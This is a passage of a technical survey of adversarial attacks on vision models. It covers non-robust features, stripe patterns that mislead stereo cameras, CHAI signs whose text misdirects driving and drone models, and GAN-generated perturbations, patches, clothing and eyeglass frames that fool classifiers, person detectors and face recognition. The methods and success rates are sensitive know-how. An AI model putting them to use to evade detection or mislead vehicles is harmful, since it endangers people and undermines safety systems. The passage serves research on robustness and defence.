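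In their definitions, a feature f turns an image into a number, and the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[y · f(x)] is above zero. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

If the average is 0.3 and an attacker can lower the value by 0.5 on every image, the average falls to −0.2. The feature helps classify ordinary photographs but misleads the classifier under attack, so it is useful but non-robust.

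To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed CIFAR-10 images until a standard classifier assigned each one a different class, then used that class as the image's label. A photograph of a dog, for example, might receive a faint perturbation towards "horse" and the label "horse", which would appear to be wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

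In one version, the wrong class was chosen at random for each image. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong class, so all dog images were labelled "horse". A network that learned from the visible shapes in this stricter set would call every real dog a horse, so a network trained on it can do well on the ordinary test only by learning from the perturbations. The network trained on this set labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figure was 64.4%.

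In the reverse experiment, they built a training set restricted to features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with some resistance to attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated both kinds of experiment with similar results.

Three replies to the original paper proposed other explanations. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also carried weak traces of robust features. He trained a linear model on robust features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the random version, so leakage explains part of that result. On the strict version it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing.

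*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the perturbations are not necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training photographs it labelled wrongly, and trained a new network on them with those wrong labels. In his view, the labels pass on what the first network had learned, a process known as distillation. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the first network's features are precisely what the labels pass on.

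Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that exploit quirks of a single network in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Each step pushed the target network towards the wrong class while keeping ten similar networks on the correct one. The attack succeeded on 98.6% of images against its target, but only 0.8% transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. He then repeated the strict training experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table compares his results with the others.

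| Training images | Labels | Experiment | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Correct | Ilyas and colleagues | 95.3% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | That class | Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class | That class | Ilyas and colleagues | 43.7% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class (max-norm PGD) | That class | Nakkiran | 23.7% |
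| The same, with perturbations that do not transfer | That class | Nakkiran | 2.5% |
| Unaltered, but mislabelled by a weak network | The wrong labels | Wallace | 49.7% |

When the training images contained perturbations that do not transfer between networks, the new network learned the visible shapes and attached the wrong labels to them. So some adversarial examples come from useful features and others do not. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also take the result as support for a link between features and transfer, since the new network learned nothing from the perturbations that failed on other networks.

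These experiments used small perturbations, so they provide only indirect evidence about fooling images and patches. Wallace's reply is the most relevant. He ran a digit classifier on pictures of clothing, then trained a new network on those pictures with the resulting nonsense labels, such as "8" for a dress. The new network recognised 91.04% of real digits. Pictures without digits evidently contain features that a digit classifier uses, much as static can contain features of a lion. If transfer is a sign of shared features, many universal perturbations and fooling images use them too. The person-detector patch, which transferred poorly, may depend more on the quirks of YOLOv2.

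The three explanations are compatible. A nearly linear model can add up many weak features, and a patch can contain enough of them to outweigh the features of a banana in the same image.

### Stripes, signs, shadows and stickers

Some patterns that mislead models are not strange at all. Plain stripes can confuse a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side and works out distance by finding the same point in both pictures. The nearer the point, the more it shifts between them:

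distance = f · B / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and s the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 m, a car 15 m away shifts by 20 pixels. If the car carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a stripe in one picture matches its true partner at a shift of 20, but it matches the neighbouring stripes at 10 and 30 equally well. Those shifts correspond to 30 m and 10 m.

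The University of Florida's press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reports that researchers there and in Japan found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, part of the pattern appeared close enough to trigger braking. The release gives no success rates. Ambiguity is the more likely cause in the conventional algorithms, which aren't trained on photographs and so can't fail because a pattern is unfamiliar. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that a fence can produce the same ambiguity without an attacker.

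A readable sign can attack a model through the meaning of its text. Luis Burbano and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, developed an attack called CHAI, in which a language model proposes and refines a sign's wording and the attacker then adjusts its colours, font, size and position. The Decoder reports that the signs misdirected DriveLM, a driving model, in 81.8% of attempts. In one example, DriveLM selected a left turn across a crossing with pedestrians on it. Signs also led a simulated drone to land on a crowded roof in 68.1% of attempts, and printed signs worked on a small robot vehicle in over 87%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of English and Spanish also worked.

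Whether a model follows a sign depends on more than the sign's wording. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes a sign reading "Proceed" that DriveLM ignored in black on neon green but followed in yellow on a darker green. Both versions are equally plain to a human reader, and the researchers do not fully understand why the model treated them differently. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, told Ismail that such signs would matter only to a car controlled solely by a model of this kind.

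One CHAI test falls outside the strict definition of an adversarial example because it might well have fooled a person looking for a police car. The words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car made CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, follow the wrong vehicle. CHAI succeeded in 95.5% of attempts against CloudTrack.

Wei and colleagues list a black-box attack on traffic-sign recognition that uses a shadow, which is a natural pattern, and an attack on face recognition that uses ordinary cartoon stickers. In the sticker attack, the attacker doesn't compute a pattern and searches only for the position and rotation at which the recogniser fails. The attack works because the search finds where an ordinary change does the most harm, not because the sticker is strange or has a particular meaning. Wei and colleagues call both the shadows and the stickers "meaningful" patches, in contrast to "meaningless"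 ones such as the printed eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues.

### Natural inputs that models get wrong

Models also fail on natural photographs, which are neither synthetic nor adversarial, even when they are rare. The version of AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues used mislabeled 42.6% of ordinary test photographs. Ilyas and colleagues note in their answer to Wallace that a moderately accurate model may associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse on a green background as a frog.

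If an attacker searches a photo library for pictures that a moderation system misses and uploads one, the picture is adversarial but not synthetic. Similarly, a striped fence that happens to confuse a robot is a natural failure, but it would be an attack made of ordinary material if someone had chosen its spacing for that effect. Synthetic patterns are also not always attacks. Nguyen and colleagues entered some of their images in a university museum's art competition, and the museum accepted and displayed them.

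An attacker who uses synthetic patterns is not limited to the features of real objects, which is why the computed toaster patch worked better than the photograph of a toaster. However, the pattern may be easier to detect. Nguyen and colleagues tried to exploit this by retraining their ImageNet classifier with 9,000 fooling images labeled as a separate class. When they evolved new images against the retrained network, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%.

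That defence was narrower than it appears from the figures. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the new class. People had evolved these pictures with the same kind of program, so the network had learned to recognise that program's output, not what makes an image unrecognisable. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not help on MNIST, where evolution still found images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. A defender cannot rely on an unnatural look to detect attacks that use a shadow or a legible sign.

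## Generative adversarial networks trained to produce perturbations

The attacks described so far run an optimisation or search for each new perturbation, patch or fooling image. An attacker can instead do most of the computing in advance by training a neural network to turn any input into a perturbation in one forward pass. Some attackers train this network as part of a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a method first developed to make realistic images.

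### How a GAN is trained

A GAN consists of two networks. The *generator* G turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. The *discriminator* D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real one from the training data. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) gives the objective as

min over G, max over D: E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

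where x is a real image. Training changes the discriminator to raise this value, which means probabilities near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones. It changes the generator to lower the value, which the generator can do only through the second term. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls this a zero-sum game, because whatever one network gains the other loses.

One round of training has three steps:

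1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of latent codes, and run the generator on the codes.
2. Keep the generator fixed and adjust the discriminator to raise the value.
3. Draw new codes, keep the discriminator fixed and adjust the generator to lower the value. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the discriminator to the generated image and from there to the generator's parameters.

Suppose the discriminator gives a real image a probability of 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The value is log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until its image scores 0.6, the value falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4 = −1.02. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the ideal game ends when generated images have the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. Real networks are not guaranteed to reach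 that point.

Early in training the generated images are poor, and the discriminator may give them a probability of only 0.01 of being real. The second term then barely changes when the images improve slightly. Programmers therefore usually train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. At a probability of 0.01, this changes about a hundred times as much for the same small change in the discriminator's raw score.

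### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" refers to a contest between two networks that both change during training, and the aim may be harmless, such as generating pictures of faces. An adversarial attack instead involves an attacker, who targets a model that no longer changes.

GANs can be used for purposes other than attacks, such as generating images of cats. A generator trained only to fool a fixed classifier is an attack but not a GAN, because no discriminator is trained against it. The two are also easy to confuse because papers use "adversarial loss" for both the GAN objective and the loss for fooling the target.

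### AdvGAN

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented AdvGAN, a method that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce adversarial examples. In 2017, Baluja and Fischer had already trained a network without a discriminator to output adversarial images, and Hu and Tan had used a GAN to disguise malware.

AdvGAN's generator takes an image x in place of random numbers and outputs a perturbation G(x). The sum x + G(x) goes both to a discriminator and to the target classifier f, whose parameters stay fixed. The training loss has three terms:

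L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

The weights α and β set the importance of the second and third terms.

The *fooling loss*, L_adv, is low when the classifier gives the perturbed image the target label. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues computed it as the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class, with a minimum of zero. If the target class scores 4 and the highest-scoring other class scores 7, the loss is 3. Once the target class leads, the loss is zero, and a larger lead does not reduce it further.

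The *GAN loss* is the objective above with x + G(x) in place of the generated image:

L_GAN = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(x + G(x))) ]

The GAN loss penalises perturbed images that the discriminator can distinguish from real ones. The real images come from the original class, so a perturbed image of a 3 should still look like a 3.

The *hinge loss* limits the perturbation's Euclidean length:

L_hinge = E[ max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) ]

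With c = 2, a perturbation of length 1.5 incurs no penalty, and one of length 2.6 incurs a penalty of 0.6. The limit is soft because the generator may exceed it if the other loss terms improve enough.

Without the fooling loss, the generator could output zeros for every image. This would leave the images unchanged, which fully satisfies the other two terms but produces no attack. Without the hinge loss, the generator could replace one realistic 3 with a quite different 3, which would no longer be a small change. Both consequences follow from the formulas, but Xiao and colleagues did not test either.

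With all three loss terms, the attack succeeded on 98.3% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Removing the GAN loss lowered the rate to 91.1%. Also replacing the hinge with a plain penalty on the perturbation's length, which discourages even perturbations within the limit, lowered it to 86.2%.

Removing the GAN loss weakened the attack, which is surprising because this term rewards realism and does not directly promote errors. Xiao and colleagues suggest that images closer to real ones make stronger attacks. Alternatively, the discriminator's gradients may have helped the generator train. One comparison on small images of digits is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

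### White-box and black-box results

Training the generator requires the target's parameters, but using it afterwards does not, so Xiao and colleagues call the attack *semi-whitebox*. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by up to 8 levels, it succeeded in 99.3% of attempts against a Wide ResNet.

To attack a black-box target, the attacker trains a surrogate by distillation. In *static* distillation, the surrogate learns only from the target's outputs on ordinary images, so it may differ from the target on the perturbed images used in the attack. *Dynamic* distillation alternates between training the generator against the current surrogate and retraining the surrogate on the target's outputs for the resulting images.

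| Target | Data | Clean accuracy | Success, static | Success, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | MNIST | 99.0% | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Model B | MNIST | 99.2% | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Model C | MNIST | 99.1% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The surrogate had the same design as Model C, which probably explains why static distillation worked so much better against that model. The gains from dynamic distillation require repeated queries to the target, and Xiao and colleagues do not say how many they made.

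The attack was much weaker against models with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues had published a defended MNIST model and invited others to attack it. AdvGAN reduced its accuracy to 88.93% in the white-box test and 92.76% in the black-box test. These were leading results at the time, but the model misread only about 7% of the digits in the black-box test.

### What the discriminator contributes

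Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained similar generators with a fooling loss alone. They enforced the size limit by scaling the output. For example, if the largest change was 25 levels and the limit was 10, they multiplied the whole perturbation by 0.4. The perturbation therefore could not exceed the limit, as it could with AdvGAN's soft hinge. They gave the generator one fixed random pattern to make a universal perturbation, or a particular image to make a perturbation for that image.

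The table gives the *fooling rate*, the share of ImageNet photographs whose label changes, for perturbations limited to 10 levels. The iterative algorithm is by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Perturbation | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, iterative algorithm | 78.8% | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Universal, generator | 83.7% | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Separate for each image, generator | 80.8% | 84.1% | 98.3% |

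The Inception column uses v1 of the network for the iterative algorithm and v3 for the generators. On VGG-16, the generator that receives the image did 3 points worse than the universal generator. It should have been able to do at least as well by ignoring the image and always outputting the best universal pattern, so the result suggests that training had not found the best perturbations the network could produce.

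Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator to the universal generator and report that this "led to sub-optimal results", but give no figures. This conflicts with the test by Xiao and colleagues, although the tasks differ. A universal perturbation has to work on thousands of photographs, so requiring the results to look realistic as well may leave fewer usable perturbations.

There is little evidence that a discriminator makes the pictures look better. Xiao and colleagues showed online workers 100 pairs of original and attacked photographs. The workers picked the attacked one as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 choices, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 levels on a 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changes that small are hard to see whatever method produces them, and the study included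 no comparison with a generator trained without a discriminator. For faint perturbations, the size limit may be the main reason the pictures look realistic. A discriminator can contribute more when the pattern is large enough to notice.

### When training a generator pays off

Xiao and colleagues timed the production of 1,000 adversarial examples. AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds, FGSM 0.06 seconds and an iterative optimisation more than three hours. Poursaeed and colleagues needed 0.28 milliseconds per image against Inception v3. These times exclude training. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame, so an attacker with digital access could perturb live video.

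If training takes T seconds, and one attack takes t_opt seconds by optimisation and t_gen seconds with the generator, the generator saves time overall once the number of attacks exceeds

N = T / (t_opt − t_gen)

In *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured 61.2 seconds to make one patch with the method of Brown and colleagues and 0.106 seconds with their own generator, a saving of 61.094 seconds per patch. They don't give their training time. If training took 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds, on the same hardware, the break-even number of patches would be N = 36,000 / 61.094, or about 589.3, so the generator would take less total time from the 590th patch. If training took 2 hours, it would take less total time from the 118th.

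This assumes that the attacker needs a new patch each time. A patch by Brown and colleagues works on many images, so someone who wants to put the same sticker on 590 signs computes it once and does not need a generator. With the same 10 hours of training, AdvGAN would save time over the slow optimisation after at most about 3,300 images, but it would need at least 600 million to save time over FGSM. The attacker would therefore choose AdvGAN over FGSM for its strength rather than its speed. He would also have to repeat some or all of the training whenever the operator replaced the model.

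### Patches that resemble scrawls

Liu and colleagues designed PS-GAN to make patches that look natural on a road sign. The generator alters a *seed patch*, such as a doodle from a public collection of drawings. A separate, pretrained network identifies the area of the sign that matters most to classification, and the attacker places the patch there. The loss combines a GAN term that compares the patched sign with the clean one, a term that rewards fooling the classifier, and a penalty on the difference between the altered patch and the original.

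In each training round, *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* combines every image in a batch with every patch, so 64 images and 64 patches give 4,096 attacked images. It may update the discriminator several times before each update of the generator. Its supplement lists several further measures to prevent unstable training, a problem that does not arise when a patch is optimised directly.

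The patches covered about 1.5% of the image. On German traffic signs, the target model's accuracy was 89.5% without a patch, 85.6% with the unaltered doodle and 12.5% with the PS-GAN patch. The unaltered doodle served as a control, showing that covering part of the sign did little harm by itself. Requiring the patch to resemble the doodle weakened the attack somewhat. Brown and colleagues' patches reduced accuracy to 4.7%, and PS-GAN reduced it to 1.5% only when Liu and colleagues relaxed the penalty on altering the doodle.

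For the physical test, they printed four patches, stuck them on a real "Speed Limit 20" sign and photographed it from 1 to 5 metres away and at up to 30° to either side. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2%. They did not photograph the sign with a printed, unaltered doodle as a control, but the digital control makes it unlikely that the drop came just from covering part of the sign. The test involved only one sign.

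People still noticed PS-GAN patches in a survey reported in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020). Across 102 answer sheets, participants marked images that seemed to contain a synthetic patch. They marked 89.90% of images with PS-GAN patches, 93.63% of those with patches by Brown and colleagues, and 12.15% of untouched images. The paper proposes a rival method, whose patches they marked in 36.96% of cases. The survey also asked people to look for patches, whereas a driver may notice a scrawl on a sign without suspecting an attack. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) still lists weak control over a patch's content and poor adaptation to complex scenes among the shortcomings of GAN methods.

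### Clothing with a pattern that works everywhere

A patch on a shirt may also fail when the wearer turns, because the camera then records only part of it, and a patch optimised as a whole may not work in pieces. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) generated a texture in which every piece is meant to work, so clothing can be cut from any part of it.

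The generator uses only convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position, so a larger grid of random numbers produces a larger piece of texture with the same character. Its training uses photographs of people, expectation over transformation, simulated wrinkles, and a loss that penalises roughness and high detector confidence.

The generator might then produce the same piece of texture for every input. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues train an auxiliary network to measure how much information each piece contains about the random numbers used to generate it, and they reward the generator for increasing that amount. Unlike a discriminator, the auxiliary network does not compare the texture with real cloth, and it shares the generator's training objective.

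After training, the generator is kept fixed and a small tile of its input is optimised. The tile's right edge continues into its left edge and its top edge into its bottom edge, so copies placed side by side give a seamless texture of any size.

The digital results below are average precision scores for YOLOv2, so lower scores mean a stronger attack. Hu and colleagues cut the pieces at random places, except for the whole patch.

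| Pattern | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 96.3% |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues, whole | 35.2% |
| The same patch, tiled | 82.7% |
| Tiled texture optimised without a generator | 66.4% |
| Generator, random input | 47.0% |
| Generator, optimised input | 36.2% |

An ordinary patch lost most of its effect when tiled. Random pieces of the texture made with the full method worked almost as well as the whole older patch. The comparison with the directly optimised texture is the clearest evidence that a generator can find stronger patterns, though this generator had no discriminator.

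Hu and colleagues printed the textures on polyester and had a tailor make T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. The attack succeeds in a frame if the detector outputs no sufficiently accurate box above a confidence threshold. The published success rates are averages over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. If the detector finds a person with a confidence of 0.55, the attack fails at five thresholds and succeeds at four, so that frame contributes 44%. At a low threshold, the attack would succeed less often than the averages suggest.

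| T-shirt made for | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random colours) | 8.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| YOLOv2 | 74.3% | 52.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 51.8% | 70.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.7% | 23.7% | 93.0% | 84.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 54.7% | 35.9% | 87.3% | 85.5% |

Shirts made for the two YOLO detectors had almost no effect on the other two detectors, but shirts made for those two worked fairly well on YOLOv2. For YOLOv3, Hu and colleagues first halved the size of the frames so that people appeared at the scale where the pattern worked best. An attacker can't resize the frames from someone else's camera, so the YOLOv3 figures overstate how well the attack would work in practice.

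The YOLOv2 texture worked much better on a dress (89.3%) than on a skirt (28.7%), where less of the pattern is visible to the camera. The attack almost always succeeded from the front and back but did so less often from the side. With the T-shirt, its success rate dropped from 79.1% at 1.6 metres to 25.7% at 7 metres, a short distance for a surveillance camera. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes a 2023 successor, AdvCaT, which computes a camouflage texture by rendering the clothes in 3D.

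### Recent generators aim at transfer

The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) groups GANs with diffusion models and other generative models as one family of attack methods. Recent work on generators that output perturbations largely concerns transfer to unknown models, and most of the changes are to the loss function.

*NAT* (2025) traces this development. Poursaeed and colleagues trained their generator on the classifier's final output. Later methods train the generator G to maximise the distance between F(x) and F(x + G(x)), the values that the clean and attacked images produce at an intermediate layer of the surrogate. A plausible reason this helps is that classifiers may detect similar textures and shapes in their middle layers even if they combine them differently at the end. Some methods add text-based guidance from CLIP, and *NAT* targets single neurons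 instead of a whole layer.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, finds that perturbations from generators transfer across diverse models, but success varies with the training objective. The training images need not resemble the target's, and one method in the review trains its generator on paintings or cartoons and then attacks ImageNet photographs.

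Generators also appear to help when the attacker may change only a few pixels. According to *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026), gradient methods for these sparse attacks work well on the surrogate model but transfer poorly. TSAA, a 2022 generator that chooses both the pixels and their new values, was much faster and transferred better. Poursaeed and colleagues had earlier found that the choice of surrogate also matters. Their universal perturbation for VGG-16 changed 52.2% of the labels on ResNet-152, but the one for ResNet-152 changed only 31.9% on VGG-16. Training one generator against both VGG networks raised the rate on ResNet-152 to only 54.1%.

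## Natural-looking attack inputs from generative models

AdvGAN and PS-GAN train a generator specifically for the attack. An attacker can instead take a generator already trained to make ordinary images, keep its parameters fixed, and search for a latent code whose output looks normal to people but causes the target model to make a mistake. The generator turns typical codes into images that resemble its training data, so the search mostly produces plausible images.

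An attacker who has the target's parameters can backpropagate the loss through the target and the generator to the generator's input code. Without them, the attacker tries many codes and keeps those that fool the target.

### Searching near a given input

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, start from an existing picture x and look for a similar one that receives a different label. They first need a code for x, but a generator G only turns codes into pictures, so they train a second network, the *inverter* I, to turn pictures into codes. Its training penalises the difference between x and the picture rebuilt from its code, G(I(x)), and the difference between a random code z and the code recovered from its picture, I(G(z)).

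If f is the target classifier, the attack looks for

z* = the code z closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

and the adversarial example is G(z*). The distance is between codes, not between pixels.

Suppose a code has only two numbers, one for a digit's slant and one for the thickness of its strokes, and a handwritten 5 has the code (0.2, 0.5). If the classifier labels the picture generated from (0.2, 0.9) as a 3 and the picture generated from (0.8, 0.5) as a 6, the attacker keeps the first, because its code is closer to the original, at a distance of 0.4 rather than 0.6. The real codes for digits had 64 numbers.

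The simplest version of the search draws 5,000 random codes close to I(x), runs the classifier on every resulting picture, and widens the range by 0.01 if no label changes. It requires only the classifier's labels, so it works even on a random forest, a model made of decision trees that has no gradient to follow. But against LeNet, the nearest adversarial codes were 1.61 away on average, so the search needs roughly 800,000 queries for one digit at 0.01 a step. A version that starts with a wide range and narrows it was about four times faster.

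The resulting changes are often easy to describe. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3, and sharpening a church's roof made another classifier label the building a tower.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to sentences, where every change is visible. One classifier correctly labeled "The man is walking his dog" as contradicting a statement that the man is grilling. When the search changed the sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", the classifier labeled it as implied by that statement.

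### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dispense with the original picture. They define an *unrestricted adversarial example* as any realistic image x for which

o(x) ≠ f(x)

where o(x) is the class that people see in it and f(x) the classifier's label. Slightly perturbed photographs meet this definition too, but so does a picture made from scratch. In their example, an attacker who might have put stickers on a stop sign instead manufactures a new sign, with a different font or size, that people still recognise as a stop sign.

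Song and colleagues use a GAN whose generator g takes a class as well as a code, so that g(z, 3) should always be some picture of a 3. An *auxiliary classifier* c, trained along with it, predicts the class of real and generated pictures. To make a picture of class s that the target labels t, the attacker looks for the code z that minimises

−log f(t | g(z, s)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(s | g(z, s))

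The first term is low when the target gives the wrong class t a high probability. The second keeps each of the code's m entries near its value in a random starting code z⁰. With ε = 0.1, an entry that has moved by 0.3 adds 0.2 to the sum. Without this term, every search for a given class might end at the same picture. The third term is low when the auxiliary classifier still recognises class s. Song and colleagues expect the two classifiers' errors to be largely unrelated, so a picture that fools the target may not fool the auxiliary classifier.

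They explain the attack with the linear argument used for pixels, applied instead to small changes in the entries of the code. A code has far fewer entries than a picture has pixels, so the attack has a smaller advantage over a random change.

### How people checked the class

When an attack limits how much each pixel can change, there is normally no need for a person to check that the altered image still belongs to its original class. A photograph of a dog, for example, still shows a dog if no pixel has changed by more than four levels. An image generated from scratch has no labelled original, so its class cannot be established this way.

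Pixel distance is also a poor measure of meaning. Moving a white pen stroke sideways by one pixel can switch the pixels along its edges between black and white, although the digit remains the same. The auxiliary classifier isn't a reliable measure either. *AT-GAN* (2019), which proposes another way to generate such examples, points out that this classifier may assign the intended class to a picture that doesn't look realistic to a person. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues are an extreme case.

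Song and colleagues therefore showed each picture to five online workers, who chose a class, or "N/A" if the picture was not legitimate or fitted no class. They took the majority vote as the true class. On ordinary MNIST digits, majority votes matched the official labels 99.6% of the time.

The table compares their success rates with those of perturbation attacks. The first two classifiers have *certified defences*, which come with a proof that no perturbation within a given bound can change the label of certain images. For these two classifiers, the perturbation figures are upper limits from the proofs, for ε = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. SVHN contains photographs of digits, and the task on CelebA was to label faces as female or male.

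| Defence | Data | Perturbation attack | Unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, Raghunathan and colleagues | MNIST | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Certified, Kolter and Wong | MNIST | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Adversarial training | MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarial training | SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial training | CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The proofs still hold because they never covered pictures of this kind. The two columns also measure different things. In the tests of certified defences, every generated picture had already fooled the classifier, and an attempt counted as a success when the workers saw the intended digit. The 88.8% is therefore how often the generated pictures still looked like the intended digit, rather than how often a search found an error. For the digit 1, the rate against the same classifier was only 57.3%.

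An attacker could instead raise the bound ε. Song and colleagues had to raise it to 0.31 before PGD succeeded against the first certified classifier about as often as their own attack. Workers who saw a PGD digit next to an ordinary one identified the attacked digit 92.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the generated digits. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated digits were less conspicuous but still usually recognisable as synthetic.

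Song and colleagues tested two networks with ordinary training on the digits that had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST model and passed the human vote. The networks labelled 95.1% and 92.7% of them correctly. This is further evidence that the digits were readable as the intended class, but it also means that the attack transferred poorly.

The human study by Zhao and colleagues was smaller, with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question. Participants judged 71% of the pictures made against LeNet to look handwritten, and 78% of the time they found the changes more natural than those of FGSM. They were not asked which digit they saw, so the study did not check whether the pictures kept their original class. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume a small change to the code keeps the class. If the search has turned a 5 into a real 3, a classifier that labels it "3" is correct.

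### Eyeglass frames that resemble real designs

The researchers who printed colourful eyeglass frames in 2016 to fool face recognition later tried to make the frames less conspicuous. Inconspicuousness is hard to write as a formula, so they let a discriminator learn it from pictures of real glasses. They call the resulting method *adversarial generative nets* (AGNs). Unlike a latent-code search, an AGN goes on changing the generator during the attack:

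1. The researchers collected 8,340 pictures of glasses, transferred their colours and textures to a single frame shape, and replaced colours that their printer could not produce.
2. They trained an ordinary GAN on the results until its generator could turn a code of 25 numbers into a plausible frame.
3. They resumed training with a face recogniser in the loop. Updates alternated between the discriminator and the generator, and the generator's update gave a weight of 0.25 to looking real and 0.75 to fooling the recogniser.
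4. They stopped as soon as a frame fooled the recogniser, and after one pass through the data at most, because longer runs produced conspicuous frames.

The table gives digital success rates for impersonating a randomly chosen person. An attempt succeeded if the recogniser gave the target a probability above 0.92. In this test, the 2016 method ran without its usual penalties for roughness and unprintable colours. The last column shows its results when changes were limited to 0.47 on the 0-to-1 scale to make the frames less garish.

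| Recogniser | AGN | 2016 method, any colours | 2016 method, limited changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG, 143 people | 88% | 98% | 82% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 90% | 88% | 78% |

For dodging, all three attacks succeeded every time. Looking like real glasses lowered the success rate by at most about ten percentage points, and not at all in three of the four rows. One reason may be that real frames come in so many colours and textures that the generator could use a wide range of patterns.

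Plain glasses can also confuse a recogniser. Frames from the ordinary GAN initially caused dodging in 26.87% of attempts against the larger VGG network. After the researchers added pictures of people with generated glasses to the training data, the rate was at most 4.60%, so the success of the AGN frames was not just an effect of wearing glasses.

For physical attacks, the researchers photographed each wearer in a 3D-printed frame with green markers, which the software used to fit the generated pattern to each pose. They also measured how lighting changed the frame's colours and included this in the training. They report that the printed frames worked when worn.

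### Patches that look like dogs

An adversarial patch on a shirt can look like an ordinary printed picture. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) searched the codes of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. They set its class to "dog" so that every patch would be a picture of a dog. Hu, Kung and colleagues are a different group from the one that made the tiled clothing texture.

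At each step, the generator makes a patch, and software pastes it onto the clothes of people in a batch of photographs. The loss is the detector's highest product of objectness and "person" score in each photograph, averaged over the batch, plus a small penalty for total variation. Backpropagation then changes the code, and they clip each of its entries to between −τ and τ. Codes near zero give the most realistic pictures because the generator was trained mostly on such codes, so a smaller τ favours realism over attack strength. They usually set τ to 50, which is very loose, since almost all training codes had entries between −3 and 3.

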